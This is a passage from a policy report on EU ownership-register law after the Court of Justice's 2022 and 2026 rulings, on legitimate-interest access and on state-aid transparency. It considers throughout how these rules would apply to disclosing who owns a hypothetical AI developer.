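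OpenLux shows the kind of reporting that a legitimate-interest requirement can prevent. The reporters did not know beforehand which companies mattered, and found out by going through the whole register. Someone who has to name a company and explain the request can check an existing suspicion but will rarely discover a new one. Zigo adds that reporters shut out of official data depend on leaks, which arrive unpredictably. But OpenLux also involved what worried the judges in paragraph 43, because private parties copied and stored an entire national register and searched it for rich people, most of whom had broken no law.

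Lawyers for the plaintiffs, quoted by The Irish Times, called the ruling a victory for data protection over politicised campaigning. Scholars were more measured. Zigo cites Brewczyńska's argument that the readers who matter can still get access by showing a legitimate interest, and Siems's view that publishing every owner online for everyone may have gone too far. Transparency International EU said the decision set Europe back years, but welcomed its recognition of the press and civil society. Brewczyńska's argument holds only if those readers get access promptly, which depends on rules the EU wrote after the ruling.

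Britain is outside the EU, so its register stayed open. DLA Piper notes that owners could still bring a similar challenge in English courts under the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life but contains no separate right to data protection.

After striking down the public's right of access, the Court saw no need to answer WM's question about how to define the exemption for people at risk. But journalists and campaigners can still apply to read entries, so owners still want the exemption, and on 29 May 2026 the Luxembourg District Court sent the Court of Justice new questions about it. According to Chambers' *Act II before the CJEU* (2026), written by lawyers acting in the case, the Luxembourg court asked whether an owner must prove a specific personal threat or need only belong to a vulnerable group, whether a register can hide facts that are already public, and whether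 a "disproportionate risk" includes a risk to the security of a state.

### Seventeen shareholders in Latvia

The 2022 ruling struck down an EU rule that required governments to open their registers to the public. It left some room to argue that a government could still choose to open its register under its own law. *Jautiva*, decided on 3 September 2026, left less room for that argument. The Court invented the case's name, as it now does for many cases.

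Latvia published the details of every shareholder in every public limited company, a type of company that can issue shares to the public. Seventeen minority shareholders of one such company complained to the country's Constitutional Court. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-798/24* (2026), a press release on the ruling, the online entry for an individual included:

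- the person's full name and personal identification number, or date of birth if they had no number;
- the number, date and issuing authority of an identity document;
- a contact address and an email address;
- the class, number and nominal value of their shares, and the votes attached.

Anyone, including identity thieves, could download these entries in bulk without saying who they were. The shareholders told the Constitutional Court that there was a high risk of dishonest use.

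According to the Latvian court, the law was meant to make business transparent for the protection of third parties, to prevent money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction, and to help enforce sanctions. The Court held first that EU company law does not require countries to publish all shareholders. It then tested the Latvian law against the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law.

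On the first aim, it held that publishing every shareholder, minority holders in particular, "does not appear to serve any useful purpose". This is harsher than the 2022 ruling, in which the judges accepted that public access helped against money laundering but objected that it went too far. The reason is probably that a supplier or lender wants to know who can sign for a company and who decides what it does, and someone with 1% of the shares can do neither. Publishing that person's name and email address therefore does not protect people who deal with the company.

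As in 2022, the other two aims failed because Latvia could have admitted only readers with a legitimate interest, a milder measure. For sanctions, it could also have limited disclosure to data about people on a sanctions list. The Court added that bulk downloads by anonymous users left shareholders without enough protection. Cobalt, the law firm that represented the shareholders, said the judgment set a clear limit on public access to personal data.

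### Would a public list of AI developers' owners survive?

Neither judgment dealt with anything like a public list of the large owners of the five or ten companies that train the most capable AI models. We can only infer how a court would treat such a list if the EU or a member state published one. The two rulings bind only the EU and its member states, so New York can still publish whatever American law allows.

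Many of the names would belong to companies, such as Amazon and Google, which hold stakes in Anthropic. Articles 7 and 8 applied in 2022 because the registers identified individuals, so an entry stating that a cloud company owns 14% of a developer would probably not interfere with the rights they protect. The cloud company could still object that the figure was a trade secret, an issue that neither ruling covers in much detail.

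This would make the list easier to defend but less informative. At Larkmoor, the imaginary developer from earlier sections, the list could name Reyes's investment company without much difficulty. To show who stood behind the company, it would have to name Ana Reyes, and then the Charter would apply in full. For Larkmoor's founder, the Charter would apply from the start, even though the founder's role is widely reported, because disclosing personal data counts as an interference whether or not the data are sensitive.

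The judges would probably call the interference serious again, since they care about how many people can read the data and what those people can do with it, but this is hard to predict. A national register let readers connect WM to 36 companies, whereas a list of ten developers would give a thinner profile, with one or perhaps two stakes for each person. But if the press has reported a developer's valuation, a single percentage could still reveal most of a person's fortune.

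Under the 2022 ruling, the aim of a public register of who controls AI developers would matter most. Openness alone would fail as a justification, as it did when the Council argued for it, so lawmakers would have to name the harm they wanted to prevent. If they feared that a hostile state might secretly control a developer, the ruling's reasoning would count against publication, since a confidential filing would be enough. If they wanted customers, investors and voters to judge whose interests a widely used model serves, closing the register would defeat its purpose, because those people would need to see the information themselves.

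Pitruzzella's remark about businesses that affect the fundamental interests of society would help a government make that case, but the judges did not adopt it. Public funding of the developer would help more, because the Court linked transparency to the use of public funds and had already considered, in a 2010 ruling on farm subsidies, how far recipients must accept publicity. A government could therefore more easily defend publishing the owners of a developer that received a large subsidy than those of one that had raised all its money privately.

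Even if public disclosure served a good aim, the Court would ask whether a milder measure could achieve it. The existing legitimate-interest test would not fit, since paragraph 74 is about journalists and campaigners who work on money laundering. A reporter who wants to know who appoints a developer's directors might have no claim under it. Lawmakers could write a separate test for AI developers, but people who may do business with a company also have a legitimate interest, and for a developer with hundreds of millions of users, that group includes much of the adult population. A government could argue that such a test would delay access and exclude almost nobody, though the judges might answer that it would at least create a record of who had looked.

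After *Jautiva*, it matters how large a holding must be before the holder's name is published. A list confined to people who can outvote the others, appoint directors or veto major decisions would differ greatly from what Latvia did. A list of everyone with 5% of the shares would be closer, since a 5% holder usually has no control over the company, and a government would have to explain what the public learns from the name. Reyes is also, strictly, a minority shareholder, with 40% of Larkmoor's equity and 21% of its votes. The press release on *Jautiva* gives no threshold above which a minority stake matters, so a lawmaker would be safer choosing a test based on power over the company than one based on a low percentage alone.

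Choosing which data to publish is the easiest part to get right. The law could give a complete list of what the public sees, rather than a minimum introduced by "at least". A name, a range for the size of the stake and a description of any special rights would be enough. Readers could tell the owners of ten famous companies apart without dates of birth.

Protecting owners at risk would be difficult. With perhaps a few dozen people on the list, officials could examine each request for an exemption properly, which is hard to do with a register of millions. But on so short a list, a withheld name would stand out. If Larkmoor's entry showed an unnamed holder with 40%, reporters would know where to look and would probably have the name within a week. To work, an exemption would have to hide the stake as well as the name, and readers would then wrongly believe they had seen every large owner.

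## Access for those who can show a legitimate interest

When the Court of Justice closed the EU's public registers in 2022, it accepted that some outsiders still had a good reason to read them. Eighteen months later, the EU built on that idea in Directive (EU) 2024/1640, often called the Sixth Anti-Money Laundering Directive, which sets out a procedure for admitting people who can demonstrate a "legitimate interest". The EU had already used that phrase in a 2015 rule, which worked badly. Kiepe (2023), in *Striking a balance*, an essay for Open Ownership, blames the rule's lack of detail, which left journalists and campaigners either shut out or hampered by restrictive procedures. The new directive is far more detailed.

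Article 11 gives police, tax offices, sanctions authorities and EU bodies such as Europol immediate, free access, and the company does not learn that they looked. Banks and other businesses that must check their customers can also search, sometimes for a fee. Austria's finance ministry (Bundesministerium für Finanzen) reports in *Fachliche News 2026/01* (2026) that by July 2026 a link between national registers let both groups search those of most member states.

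### Who may look, and at what

Everyone else comes under Article 12, the European Union's *Specific access rules to beneficial ownership registers for persons with legitimate interest* (2024). It lists ten groups that automatically count as having an interest once they prove that they belong to the group. These are the ones that matter most here:

| Reader | Must show a link to the company? | Sees past owners and the ownership structure? |
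|---|---|---|
| Journalists working on money laundering | No | Yes |
| Campaign groups and academics working on money laundering | No | Yes |
| People likely to do business with the company | Yes | No |
| Anti-money-laundering authorities outside the EU | Yes, in a specific case | Yes |
| Public bodies awarding contracts | Yes, for bidders and winners | No |

The other five are company registries, two kinds of authority that manage EU funds, banks outside the EU checking a customer, and firms that sell compliance products to banks. Anyone else can apply case by case.

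All these readers see the basic details that the 2018 directive had opened to everyone, such as the owner's name and the size of the stake. The EU dropped the words "at least", which had troubled the Court, but the drafters of Austria's new law still treat these details as a minimum. Past owners matter because someone under suspicion can transfer their shares before a reporter looks. The ownership history must include companies dissolved in the previous five years.

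Each register must log its readers, and an owner can ask for the log under the GDPR. The register may not reveal anything that would identify a journalist or a civil society organisation working on money laundering, so the owner learns only the reader's function or occupation. Even an occupation can identify a reporter. If Reyes, the largest shareholder in the imaginary developer Larkmoor, learns on Monday that a journalist has read her entry and a reporter telephones on Tuesday, she can guess who it was. Transparency International Deutschland (2026), commenting on a German draft law, asked for a delay before owners hear of a search, so that they cannot take countermeasures or retaliate during the research.

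Owners can ask to be left out if they face a disproportionate risk of kidnapping, blackmail or similar harm. Article 15 of the European Union's 2024 directive, *Exceptions to the access rules to beneficial ownership registers*, requires governments to offer this exemption, which was optional in 2018. Officials must examine each case in detail and publish yearly figures on how many exemptions they granted and why.

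These decisions can be hard. In an Austrian case on Jusline, a legal database, a woman asked the register to hide her details because burglars had broken into her home and stolen the family jewellery. The burglary shows that she has been a target, but not that the burglars found her through the register or that future burglars would. One question now before the Court of Justice is how specific a threat must be.

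### One journalist's application

On 9 October 2023 an Austrian journalist asked the finance ministry, which runs the country's ownership register, for information on a company suspected of evading EU sanctions against Russia. The journalist had specific indications that the company's current entry was wrong and wanted past entries, the full chain of ownership and the supporting documents to prove it. Austria's constitutional court, the Verfassungsgerichtshof, describes the request in *Beschluss E 2888/2024* (2025).

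The ministry took six months to refuse the journalist's application, saying that only banks and others with a duty to check customers could see that much information. A lower court agreed. On 7 October 2025, two years after the application, Austria's constitutional court struck down the restriction because it violated journalists' freedom of expression, according to a summary by Italy's constitutional court (Corte costituzionale, 2025). The Austrian court also annulled the lower court's decision and awarded the journalist €2,856 in costs (Verfassungsgerichtshof, *Aufhebung des angefochtenen Erkenntnisses im Anlassfall*, 2025).

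The same request would now follow the steps in Article 13, the European Union's *Procedure for the verification and mutual recognition of a legitimate interest* (2024). The Austrian Parliament's *Erläuterungen*, the explanatory notes to the draft of Austria's new law, add the local details. The journalist first logs in with an electronic identity card, or identifies themselves by video if their home country has not connected its cards to the European system. They then submit documents that prove their occupation. They no longer have to explain what connects them to the company, which was the usual obstacle under the older national rules.

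Since 10 November 2026 the register has had 12 working days to answer a request. Austria pauses the deadline while officials wait for missing documents, then gives them seven more working days. If requests suddenly surge, a register can extend the deadline twice, by 12 working days each time, so the longest ordinary wait is 36 working days, or just over seven weeks.

If the register approves the request, the journalist gets a certificate that lasts three years, and the register must answer later requests within seven working days. Officials can normally recheck the journalist's occupation only after a year, and the journalist must report a change of job. A register in another member state has to accept the certificate as proof of occupation, but it will still check the journalist's identity and can refuse on other grounds.

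A register that refuses access must give its reasons, and the applicant can challenge them. Austria's drafters wanted to send an informal notice first and issue a formal decision only on request. They explained that many applicants gave no adequate reason and could not be reached afterwards, and that some did not know they had applied. This is a fair account of the work involved in vetting applicants, but a reporter on a deadline must now request a formal decision before appealing.

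A successful applicant would receive much of what the Austrian journalist went to court for, including past owners and a description of the ownership structure. The directive does not expressly entitle anyone to the supporting documents, or to a search by the owner's name, which the journalist had also wanted.

### The interest must concern financial crime

Applicants other than the public bodies on the list need a purpose connected with money laundering, terrorist financing or a predicate offence (a crime, such as corruption, that produces the money to be laundered). A register's operator can refuse or revoke access if it has a reasonable concern that someone will use the data for anything else.

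A researcher who wants to know who controls an AI company therefore does not qualify on that ground alone, nor does a customer who wants to know whose interests a model serves. Likely business partners qualify only if they want to keep a transaction clear of money laundering and can show a link to the particular company. A reporter who already holds a certificate could open any company's entry, including an AI developer's. But if the reporter used that access for an article about boardroom power, the register would have grounds to withdraw the certificate.

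But EU registers may soon hold some of the information such a researcher wants. Transparency International EU's *European Union's regulatory legislative framework on beneficial ownership* (2026) reproduces the main provisions of Regulation (EU) 2024/1624, which applies from 10 July 2027. Under the regulation, a non-EU company will have to report its owners if, among other things, it buys real estate in the EU or wins a public contract there. An American developer that bought land for a data centre in Spain would have to name its owners to the Spanish register.

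The filing must name every individual with 25% or more of the shares, the votes or other ownership rights, such as a claim on profits. It must also name anyone who controls the company by other means, which companies must check for even if they have already found a large shareholder. Larkmoor would have to name both Reyes and the founder. Companies listed on a regulated market are exempt.

Governments have some room to widen the permitted purposes. Austria's draft kept an existing right of access for people trying to prevent sanctions evasion, a purpose that is not on the EU's list. A country that wanted outsiders to see who controls AI developers could try to add that purpose in the same way, subject to the Charter.

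The Austrian journalist's case suggests another argument. The complaint relied on a 2016 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights about when freedom of expression includes a right to official information. The criteria are whether the information is needed for journalism or similar work, whether disclosure serves the public interest, whether the applicant acts as a public watchdog, and whether the authority already has the data. None of them is specific to money laundering, so a reporter on AI could invoke them too. The argument would be weaker than in Austria, where the journalist was investigating sanctions evasion, which the register was already partly meant to prevent.

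### Fourteen test applications

Before the 2026 rules were due, Transparency International applied for access in 14 EU countries that already had a legitimate-interest system. Its *Countdown to new EU beneficial ownership rules* reports that Ireland and Hungary refused outright. Hungary took four months to refuse and wanted proof of close legal, ownership, business or family ties to the company, although its law gives these only as examples.

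Ireland replied on the same day. Its rules allowed access only if the company was linked to a convicted person or held assets in a high-risk country. Transparency International Ireland specifies that the conviction had to be for money laundering. Journalists could therefore check the owners of a company without such assets only after someone linked to it had been convicted.

Sweden granted instant access to anyone with a working electronic identity. Belgium answered in under a week, while France and Austria took around 20 days. Germany had still not answered a March 2025 request when the organisation published its results that autumn. Spain's electronic login did not work, and the organisation's Spanish branch, which had applied separately, waited about six months for approval.

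Some barriers were practical. Nearly all the online portals required a European electronic identity, which most reporters outside the EU do not have. Applicants for Lithuania's general access contract had to complete a form with more than 20 questions. Fees ranged from nothing in six countries to €200 for a general agreement in Finland. No country supplied historical data.

These experiences come from one organisation, so they cannot show how often registers refuse journalists in general. But Transparency International specialises in corruption, knows the law and had time to pursue its requests, so a freelance reporter would probably have done worse. The new directive addresses several of the problems, including the demand for a link to the company, the open-ended waits and the missing history. It still allows fees, though only to cover the register's costs, and does not require forms in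 English.

### Late laws

The directive required member states to have some form of legitimate-interest access in their law by 10 July 2025 and to adopt the detailed rules in Articles 11, 12, 13 and 15 by 10 July 2026. Most of the rest is due on 10 July 2027.

Many governments have been late in carrying out the rules. MLex's *Eleven EU states pressed to fully implement money-laundering rules* (2025) reports that the Commission notified 11 states in September 2025 that they had not fully carried out the requirements due that July. On 25 September 2026 the Commission sent 18 states letters of formal notice, the first step in legal action against a member state, over the 2026 rules. Seven states, including Germany, Belgium and Poland, were on both lists.

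The 18 countries had until 25 November to respond. *Two months on* (Abbott Pugh, 2026), published that day for OpenCheck, which tracks access to ownership data, reports each country's progress. Only Austria had new rules in force, which took effect on 5 November and also cover earlier applications. Greece had passed a law but had not started accepting applications. Germany, Poland and the Netherlands had bills in parliament, Bulgaria had closed a consultation, and Estonia had announced a change of plan. Abbott Pugh found no new steps in the other 11.

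Some of the 18 states that received letters, including France and Luxembourg, already gave journalists some access to their registers. A state can receive a letter merely because it has not reported its laws to the Commission. If a state's reply is unsatisfactory, the Commission can issue a reasoned opinion, which is a formal demand to comply, and then take the state to the Court of Justice. When the deadline for replies expired, the Commission had not announced what it would do.

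Even where the law is in force, part of the system depends on the Commission. Article 14 requires it to write standard forms for applications and refusals, and a common procedure for recognising another country's certificate. Austria's drafters still described those rules as a future measure.

### Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man

The three Crown Dependencies are self-governing islands that belong neither to the United Kingdom nor to the EU, and many foreign investors hold assets through companies there. In 2019 they promised Britain that they would open their registers to the public. After the legal challenge in the EU, they paused that plan and said they would follow the EU's approach.

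None of the islands had done so by the EU's July 2026 deadline. Transparency International UK's *Opening Up Offshore Secrecy II* (2026), an assessment dated 23 November, found that they planned narrower access, open only to applications from journalists, civil society organisations working against money laundering and companies that run digital customer checks. Officials would judge each request separately, so a reporter would not get the general access that the EU directive gives. Those given access would not see past owners or when someone became an owner.

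The assessment found that only Guernsey had confirmed it would not reveal applicants' personal details to owners who asked for them. In Jersey and the Isle of Man, investigators would risk being identified to the people they were investigating.

Guernsey Press' *P&R agrees move for more transparency about owners* (2026) reports that Guernsey officials will aim to decide applications for ownership information within 10 working days and will not tell owners about disclosures. Applicants will need to show that they want the information to prevent, detect or investigate financial crime, which sounds broader than money laundering alone. The scheme is not due to start until later in 2027, and at first only people in Britain and the other Crown Dependencies will be able to apply, so a reporter in Germany could not apply directly.

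### Whether vetted readers can find anything new

The Tax Justice Network's *Privacy Washing and Beneficial Ownership Transparency* (2024) argues that limiting access to people with a legitimate interest makes ownership transparency ineffective. An investigation like OpenLux would be hard to repeat under the German draft law, because approved users would still have to look up one company at a time, pay for each query and receive the answer as a PDF. Transparency International Deutschland points out that these users could not search by the owner's name or download data in bulk, so they could not see which companies belong to the same person.

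The cost of extracts is a smaller problem than finding out which companies to ask for. WM, the businessman in the 2022 case, was linked to 36 companies. Extracts for all of them would cost €144 at Austria's price of €4 each, but a reporter who knew only WM's name would not know which companies to request.

Owners can reply, as the Court did in 2022, that nobody can control what anonymous readers do with the data. Kiepe adds that a reader in a country with weak data protection law may never have to answer for misuse. Letting people search only by company name makes it harder to compile profiles of individuals. In *Informationelle Selbstbestimmung wirtsch. Berechtigter bei Maßgaben zum Transparenzregister wahren* (2024), a German lobbying entry on behalf of family businesses, the Stiftung Familienunternehmen und Politik likewise asks for the law to define legitimate interest in a way that protects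 owners.

This argument supports checking who readers are more strongly than it supports limiting what approved readers can do. A register that checks a reporter's identity and occupation and logs each search can trace misuse whether the reporter opens one file or 10,000. EU law generally allows people to process only the personal data they need, but Kiepe suggests that a bulk dataset can meet this requirement when a journalist needs it to find suspicious patterns. Germany could therefore offer name searches and downloads to certified readers without reopening its register to the public. A leak from one reader's computer would then expose far more people, so such access would need stricter security conditions.

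Vetting also lets a government decide who may investigate companies, including companies close to that government, and better search tools would not change this. The EU's certificates offer a partial way around the problem. A Hungarian journalist turned away in Budapest could apply in Vienna, and the Hungarian register would then have to accept the Austrian certificate as proof of occupation. The register could still refuse access by claiming that the journalist would misuse the data, and the journalist would have to challenge that refusal in Hungary.

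## The European Union's database of state aid

In its 2022 ruling on ownership registers, the Court of Justice held that openness alone did not justify publishing the names of private owners. It treats public money differently, as it explained in a 2010 case about farm subsidies.

### Two farms in Hesse

In 2008 the EU began requiring every member state to publish each year who had received money from the EU's two farm funds. Each country's website had to show the recipients' names, towns and exact payments, and let anyone search by any of these. Two recipients in the German state of Hesse objected, which led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's 2010 judgment in *Volker und Markus Schecke GbR and Hartmut Eifert v Land Hessen*.

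Schecke was a farming partnership named after its two partners, and Eifert was a full-time farmer. They argued that outsiders could infer recipients' earnings from the payments, which made up 30% to 70% of their income, and that anonymous statistics would be enough to inform taxpayers. Hesse replied that both had consented by signing an application form that mentioned publication. The Court rejected this because the form recorded only that they were aware of the rule, not that they agreed to publication.

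The Court accepted the purpose of the list, because publication helps citizens check that officials spend the money properly and take a fuller part in debates about farm policy (paragraphs 69 and 70). But lawmakers could go no further than was strictly necessary. Several governments and the EU institutions argued that a list of large recipients would mislead taxpayers into thinking that all the money went to big farms. The Court answered that a list could select whom to name by how much they received, how often or for how long, and add general information about the rest. Lawmakers had apparently never considered this (paragraphs 81 to 83). They also could not justify the list by farming's large share of the EU budget, because transparency has no automatic priority over data protection (paragraph 85).

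The Court therefore struck down the rules for natural persons but upheld them for companies. A company can claim privacy under the EU's Charter only if its name identifies a natural person. Even then, publication is proportionate, because companies already have to publish more about themselves than individuals do, and officials could not reasonably check whether every company's name identifies someone (paragraph 87). On that reasoning, the partnership in the case, which was named after its partners, may have gained little from the ruling.

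The ruling also suggests how a list of subsidised AI companies could include their owners. A government could name the owners only where the subsidy is large or continues for years.

Under a regulation that the European Commission (2011) adopted five months later, governments still published payments to companies but no longer had to name individuals. In 2012 ARC2020, which follows European farm policy, reported a campaign group's estimate that governments had named fewer than one in ten recipients that year. The published payments came to €22 billion, out of an annual farm budget of €54 billion. According to the campaigners, some governments interpreted "natural person" very broadly to withhold data. In 2013 lawmakers required governments to name individuals again, but this time they exempted people who receive very small sums and justified the requirement at length in the law's preamble.

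### What an authority has to publish

State aid is a selective advantage that a public body gives to a business, such as a grant, a cheap loan or a tax break. EU law generally forbids it, because governments could use it to favour some firms over their competitors, but there are many exceptions. A government must normally notify the European Commission of planned aid and wait for approval, but the General Block Exemption Regulation lets it skip this step for common kinds of aid that meet set conditions. Lexxion's *The 2025 Edition of the State Aid Scoreboard* (2026) puts aid under that regulation at €60.1 billion. The regulation covers more than 80% of state aid for research, the category most likely to include grants to AI companies.

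Since 1 July 2016, authorities have had to publish their larger awards online. This lets competitors check whether a rival's aid was lawful and taxpayers see where their money went. Governments can publish either on a comprehensive website of their own or in the Transparency Award Module, the Commission's public database of individual awards. According to Interreg Europe, an EU programme for cooperation between regions, Spain, Poland and Romania chose their own sites.

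Suppose Larkmoor, the imaginary AI developer from earlier sections, sets up a German subsidiary to build a computing centre near Leipzig. On 14 September 2026 a regional ministry awards the subsidiary a research grant of €12 million. The ministry then has six months, until 14 March 2027, to publish the details that the European Commission lists:

| Field | Entry for this grant |
|---|---|
| Beneficiary | Larkmoor Leipzig GmbH |
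| Identifier | The subsidiary's German company number |
| Type of enterprise | Large |
| Region | Leipzig |
| Sector | Data processing and hosting |
| Amount of aid | €12,000,000 |
| Instrument | Grant |
| Date of granting | 14 September 2026 |
| Objective | Research and development |
| Granting authority | The regional ministry |
| Intermediary, if any | None |
| Aid measure | The Commission's case number for the scheme |

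Anyone can read the entry without registering, and the website must let readers search the data and download them as a spreadsheet. The Court objected to anonymous bulk downloads of personal data in *Jautiva*, its 2026 ruling on Latvian shareholders. The EU requires such downloads for state-aid data, which is easier to justify because most recipients are companies.

On 1 July 2023, an amendment to the block exemption rules lowered the general threshold from €500,000 to €100,000, and governments had until the start of 2024 to adapt existing schemes. For farming and fisheries the threshold is €10,000. The threshold applies to a whole project, so if two authorities each give €60,000 to the same project, both grants should appear. But the European Commission's *Encoding information in the Transparency Award Module for State aid* (2024) limits formal compliance checks to grants that cover the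 same costs for the same objective. An authority that counted research and training grants for one project separately would therefore pass the check, even though the threshold is meant to apply to the whole project.

For a loan or a guarantee, the amount the authority publishes is the estimated advantage to the company, which is usually much smaller than the sum lent. *State aid in times of crisis* (2024), a report by the European Court of Auditors, which audits EU spending, found that COVID-19 support came to about €1.1 trillion in nominal terms by the end of 2022, of which €472 billion counted as aid.

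Disclosure is even less precise for tax breaks, because the authority can publish a range instead of an exact figure. The top range under the block exemption rules is "30 million and more", so if Larkmoor received a tax advantage worth €300 million under those rules, the public might learn only that it was worth at least €30 million. The authority can also wait up to a year after the tax declaration is due before publishing this information.

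An entry also records the amount an authority promised rather than the amount it paid. The ministry does not have to correct the entry if Larkmoor cancels the computing centre and never receives the €12 million, or if the ministry pays the money and later recovers it.

### Small grants and the changes of 2026

Governments can give a company small sums, called *de minimis* aid, without the Commission's approval, because the EU assumes that they do not affect trade between member states. A reform adopted in December 2023 raised the three-year ceiling from €200,000 to €300,000. Before the reform, authorities in many countries relied on companies to declare how much they had already received.

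Since 1 January 2026, authorities have had to enter every new *de minimis* award in a central register within 20 working days. The entry gives the recipient, amount, date, authority, instrument and sector. Michie (2024), in *European Regional Aid and Subsidy Control*, reports that records must stay in the register for 10 years. Governments can use either eAIR, a new EU-wide register, or a national one. When Michie surveyed their plans, Austria, Germany, Greece, Finland, the Netherlands and Sweden were leaning towards the EU register. Poland, Italy, Portugal and several others intended to keep their own. Many worried about the extra work for authorities.

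The change will help readers find young AI companies that depend on small grants. It matters much less for frontier developers, because €300,000 is negligible next to their costs. Oddly, the authority now has 20 working days to publish a grant of €5,000 but six months to publish one of €12 million.

New block exemption rules for transport took effect on 30 March 2026 and have their own publication requirements. The general block exemption rules, which set the €100,000 threshold, were extended in 2023 and were due to expire at the end of 2026, so the threshold after that depends on what replaces them.

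### Late and missing entries

The Commission's guidance treats publication as a condition for aid to be compatible with EU law. Ireland's enterprise department (DETE) warns Irish authorities in its *Transparency Aid Module (TAM)* that if they fail to publish properly, the recipient could be ordered to repay the aid with interest. That would be a harsh way to enforce the rule, since the company would be penalised for an official's omission.

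In practice the risk looks small. According to the auditors, the Commission's only legal means of enforcing publication is to bring infringement proceedings against a member state, and by 2024 it had never done so. *Fact-finding study on the GBER transparency requirement*, which Michie, Wishlade and Mendez carried out for the Commission in 2020, found that Bulgaria, Spain, Poland, Romania and Slovakia had rules allowing fines or other financial penalties against their own authorities, but no country appeared to have ever used them.

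The same study, which covered all 27 member states and the United Kingdom, found that a very small number of authorities caused most of the delays. The type of national system explained little. This suggests that finding the slowest authorities and pressing them would be a simple remedy. But the analysis could measure delays only for awards that were eventually entered. Michie and colleagues call unreported awards a very significant gap in the data, and they recommend that governments report the number of payments each year as well as the total, so that the Commission could spot missing ones.

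Michie and colleagues' interviews in Czechia help explain why officials neglect the task. Users had trouble logging in and were unsure which payments counted towards the threshold. The two bodies that coordinate state aid saw no added value in the reporting because they did not use the data themselves.

In 2024, the auditors looked for missing awards as part of a wider review of crisis aid. Of the four countries they visited, Germany, France and the Netherlands used the Commission's database, and all three often published late. Germany and France sometimes published awards two years after the 12-month deadline for crisis aid. Some German authorities put their awards on regional websites instead, which left the central database incomplete.

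The most striking case was a French scheme that guaranteed loans during the pandemic. France had reported €123.7 billion of expenditure by the end of 2022, of which €23.6 billion was in awards too small to publish. The remaining €100.1 billion should have appeared in the database. A year later, the entries there totalled €337 million, less than 0.4% of that amount.

This was one emergency scheme, so it does not show how much ordinary aid is missing, and nobody has a reliable figure for that. The Commission compares the awards in its database with the annual spending that governments report, but the two are not directly comparable, and the spending reports also contain errors. The auditors found more than €30 billion of mistakes in German reports. For one French case, two sets of official figures differed by more than €23 billion, and the French authorities could not say which was right.

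According to the European Court of Auditors, the Commission had also published nothing about compliance, so users had no warning that the data might be unreliable. A reader who searches for Larkmoor Leipzig and finds nothing cannot tell whether the company received no aid or the ministry failed to report it. Between October 2024 and September 2025, the Commission's Joint Research Centre checked the completeness and accuracy of entries in both the EU database and the national registers. It describes this work in *Quality assessment of evaluation plans and reports* (2026).

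Poland did much better, with a register that the auditors found comprehensive and entries they found timely. Polish authorities must upload each award within seven days, and other authorities use the entries to check whether a company has already received too much aid. The 2020 finding that the type of system explained little does not necessarily conflict with this, because that analysis measured delays, while the auditors also looked at whether awards appeared at all.

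Poland has probably succeeded because its officials need the register to do their own work. Michie reports that Italy's register goes further and automatically blocks an award that would take the company over the ceiling. Estonia's rejects aid to a company that has yet to repay an illegal subsidy. Officials have trouble giving out money without using systems like these, but in countries where publication comes months after the grant, they may forget to publish and never notice.

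### Owners, computing time and shares

The entry for Larkmoor Leipzig does not name its parent company, Larkmoor. It also does not name Reyes, the founder or the cloud company. The Commission lets authorities name only the legal entity that receives the aid, because most governments preferred this, particularly where the parent company is in another country.

A reader can use the company number to look up the subsidiary elsewhere. To find the people who own or control it, the reader needs an ownership register, whose operators can refuse access to someone who only wants to know who benefits from a subsidy.

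The limits on aid apply to the whole group of companies under common control, even though the public entry names only one of them, so the ministry must already check what else the group has received. Publishing the parent's name would take little extra work. Naming the people who control the group would take more, because officials check how companies are linked to each other and do not have to trace control to a person.

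The database also makes it hard to add up aid to AI. It classifies awards by broad industry and has no category for AI, so a grant to train a language model could appear under computer programming and a grant for a data centre under data processing. The auditors noted that state aid has become more important for semiconductors and cloud infrastructure, but that the Commission lacked reliable figures for the industries it wants to promote.

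Some public support does not have to appear in the state aid database. When the French developer Mistral released its first model in September 2023, it thanked the operators of Leonardo, a supercomputer in Italy that the EU helped to pay for. Money and computing time that EU bodies hand out directly do not count as state aid, because no member state controls them. The Commission lists the recipients of its own direct grants in a separate database. Computing time that a national government provides can be state aid if the developer pays less than the market price, but someone has to estimate its value before it can appear in the state aid database.

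The database's largest gap is public investment in shares. If a public body invests on terms that a private investor would accept, the company receives no special advantage, so the investment is not state aid. The usual evidence is that private investors invested a significant amount at the same time, on the same terms and at the same risk. Bpifrance, France's public investment bank, has bought shares in Mistral alongside private funds. If it did so on the same terms, French officials had no duty to publish the investment as aid.

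Suppose a public bank buys €50 million of Larkmoor's shares at the price other investors pay, and a town gives the company €150,000 to train its staff. The town has to publish a dozen details about its grant. These rules do not require the bank to publish anything, although it now owns part of the company and may have negotiated a veto or a board seat. This makes sense for a database that exists to protect competition, because an investment at market price does not favour Larkmoor over its rivals. But someone who wants to know which governments have influence over an AI developer needs details of the bank's investment more than the town's grant, which gives the town no influence.

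Conditions attached to a loan can affect whether it counts as state aid. A legal commentary published by Lexxion on a German airport case concludes that a private investor would not make a loan that imposes public policy obligations on the borrower. If a government lent to Larkmoor cheaply on condition that it kept its computers in the country, the loan would probably be state aid, and the authority might have to publish it.

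Governments first judge for themselves whether an investment is on market terms, and they do not have to notify the Commission of one they believe is not aid. The auditors found that, apart from complaints, the Commission had no structured way to detect aid that governments failed to notify, and competitors are unlikely to complain about investments they have never heard of.

### Money from governments outside the EU

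The rules on state aid apply only to the EU's own member states. The Foreign Subsidies Regulation, adopted in 2022, covers support from other governments. It requires companies to notify the Commission before they complete certain large deals or win certain large contracts:

- **Mergers and takeovers.** Companies must notify if the target, or one of the merging companies, is based in the EU and has a turnover there of at least €500 million, and the companies involved have received more than €50 million from non-EU countries in the previous three years. Similar rules apply to joint ventures.
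- **Public contracts.** A bidder for a contract worth at least €250 million must notify if it has received at least €4 million from any one non-EU country in the previous three years.

These totals include much more than subsidies. A company must count capital, loans, guarantees and tax exemptions from foreign public bodies, as well as what those bodies pay for its goods and services at market prices. If a sovereign wealth fund outside the EU buys Larkmoor shares on the same terms as other investors, the investment counts. A similar purchase by a member state's public bank would not appear in the EU's own database.

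But a foreign state fund could buy 8% of Larkmoor without notifying the Commission, because the merger rule applies only when control of a company changes. The investment would matter only if Larkmoor later bought a large European company or bid for a very large public contract. The Commission can also investigate a foreign subsidy on its own initiative, if it learns of one.

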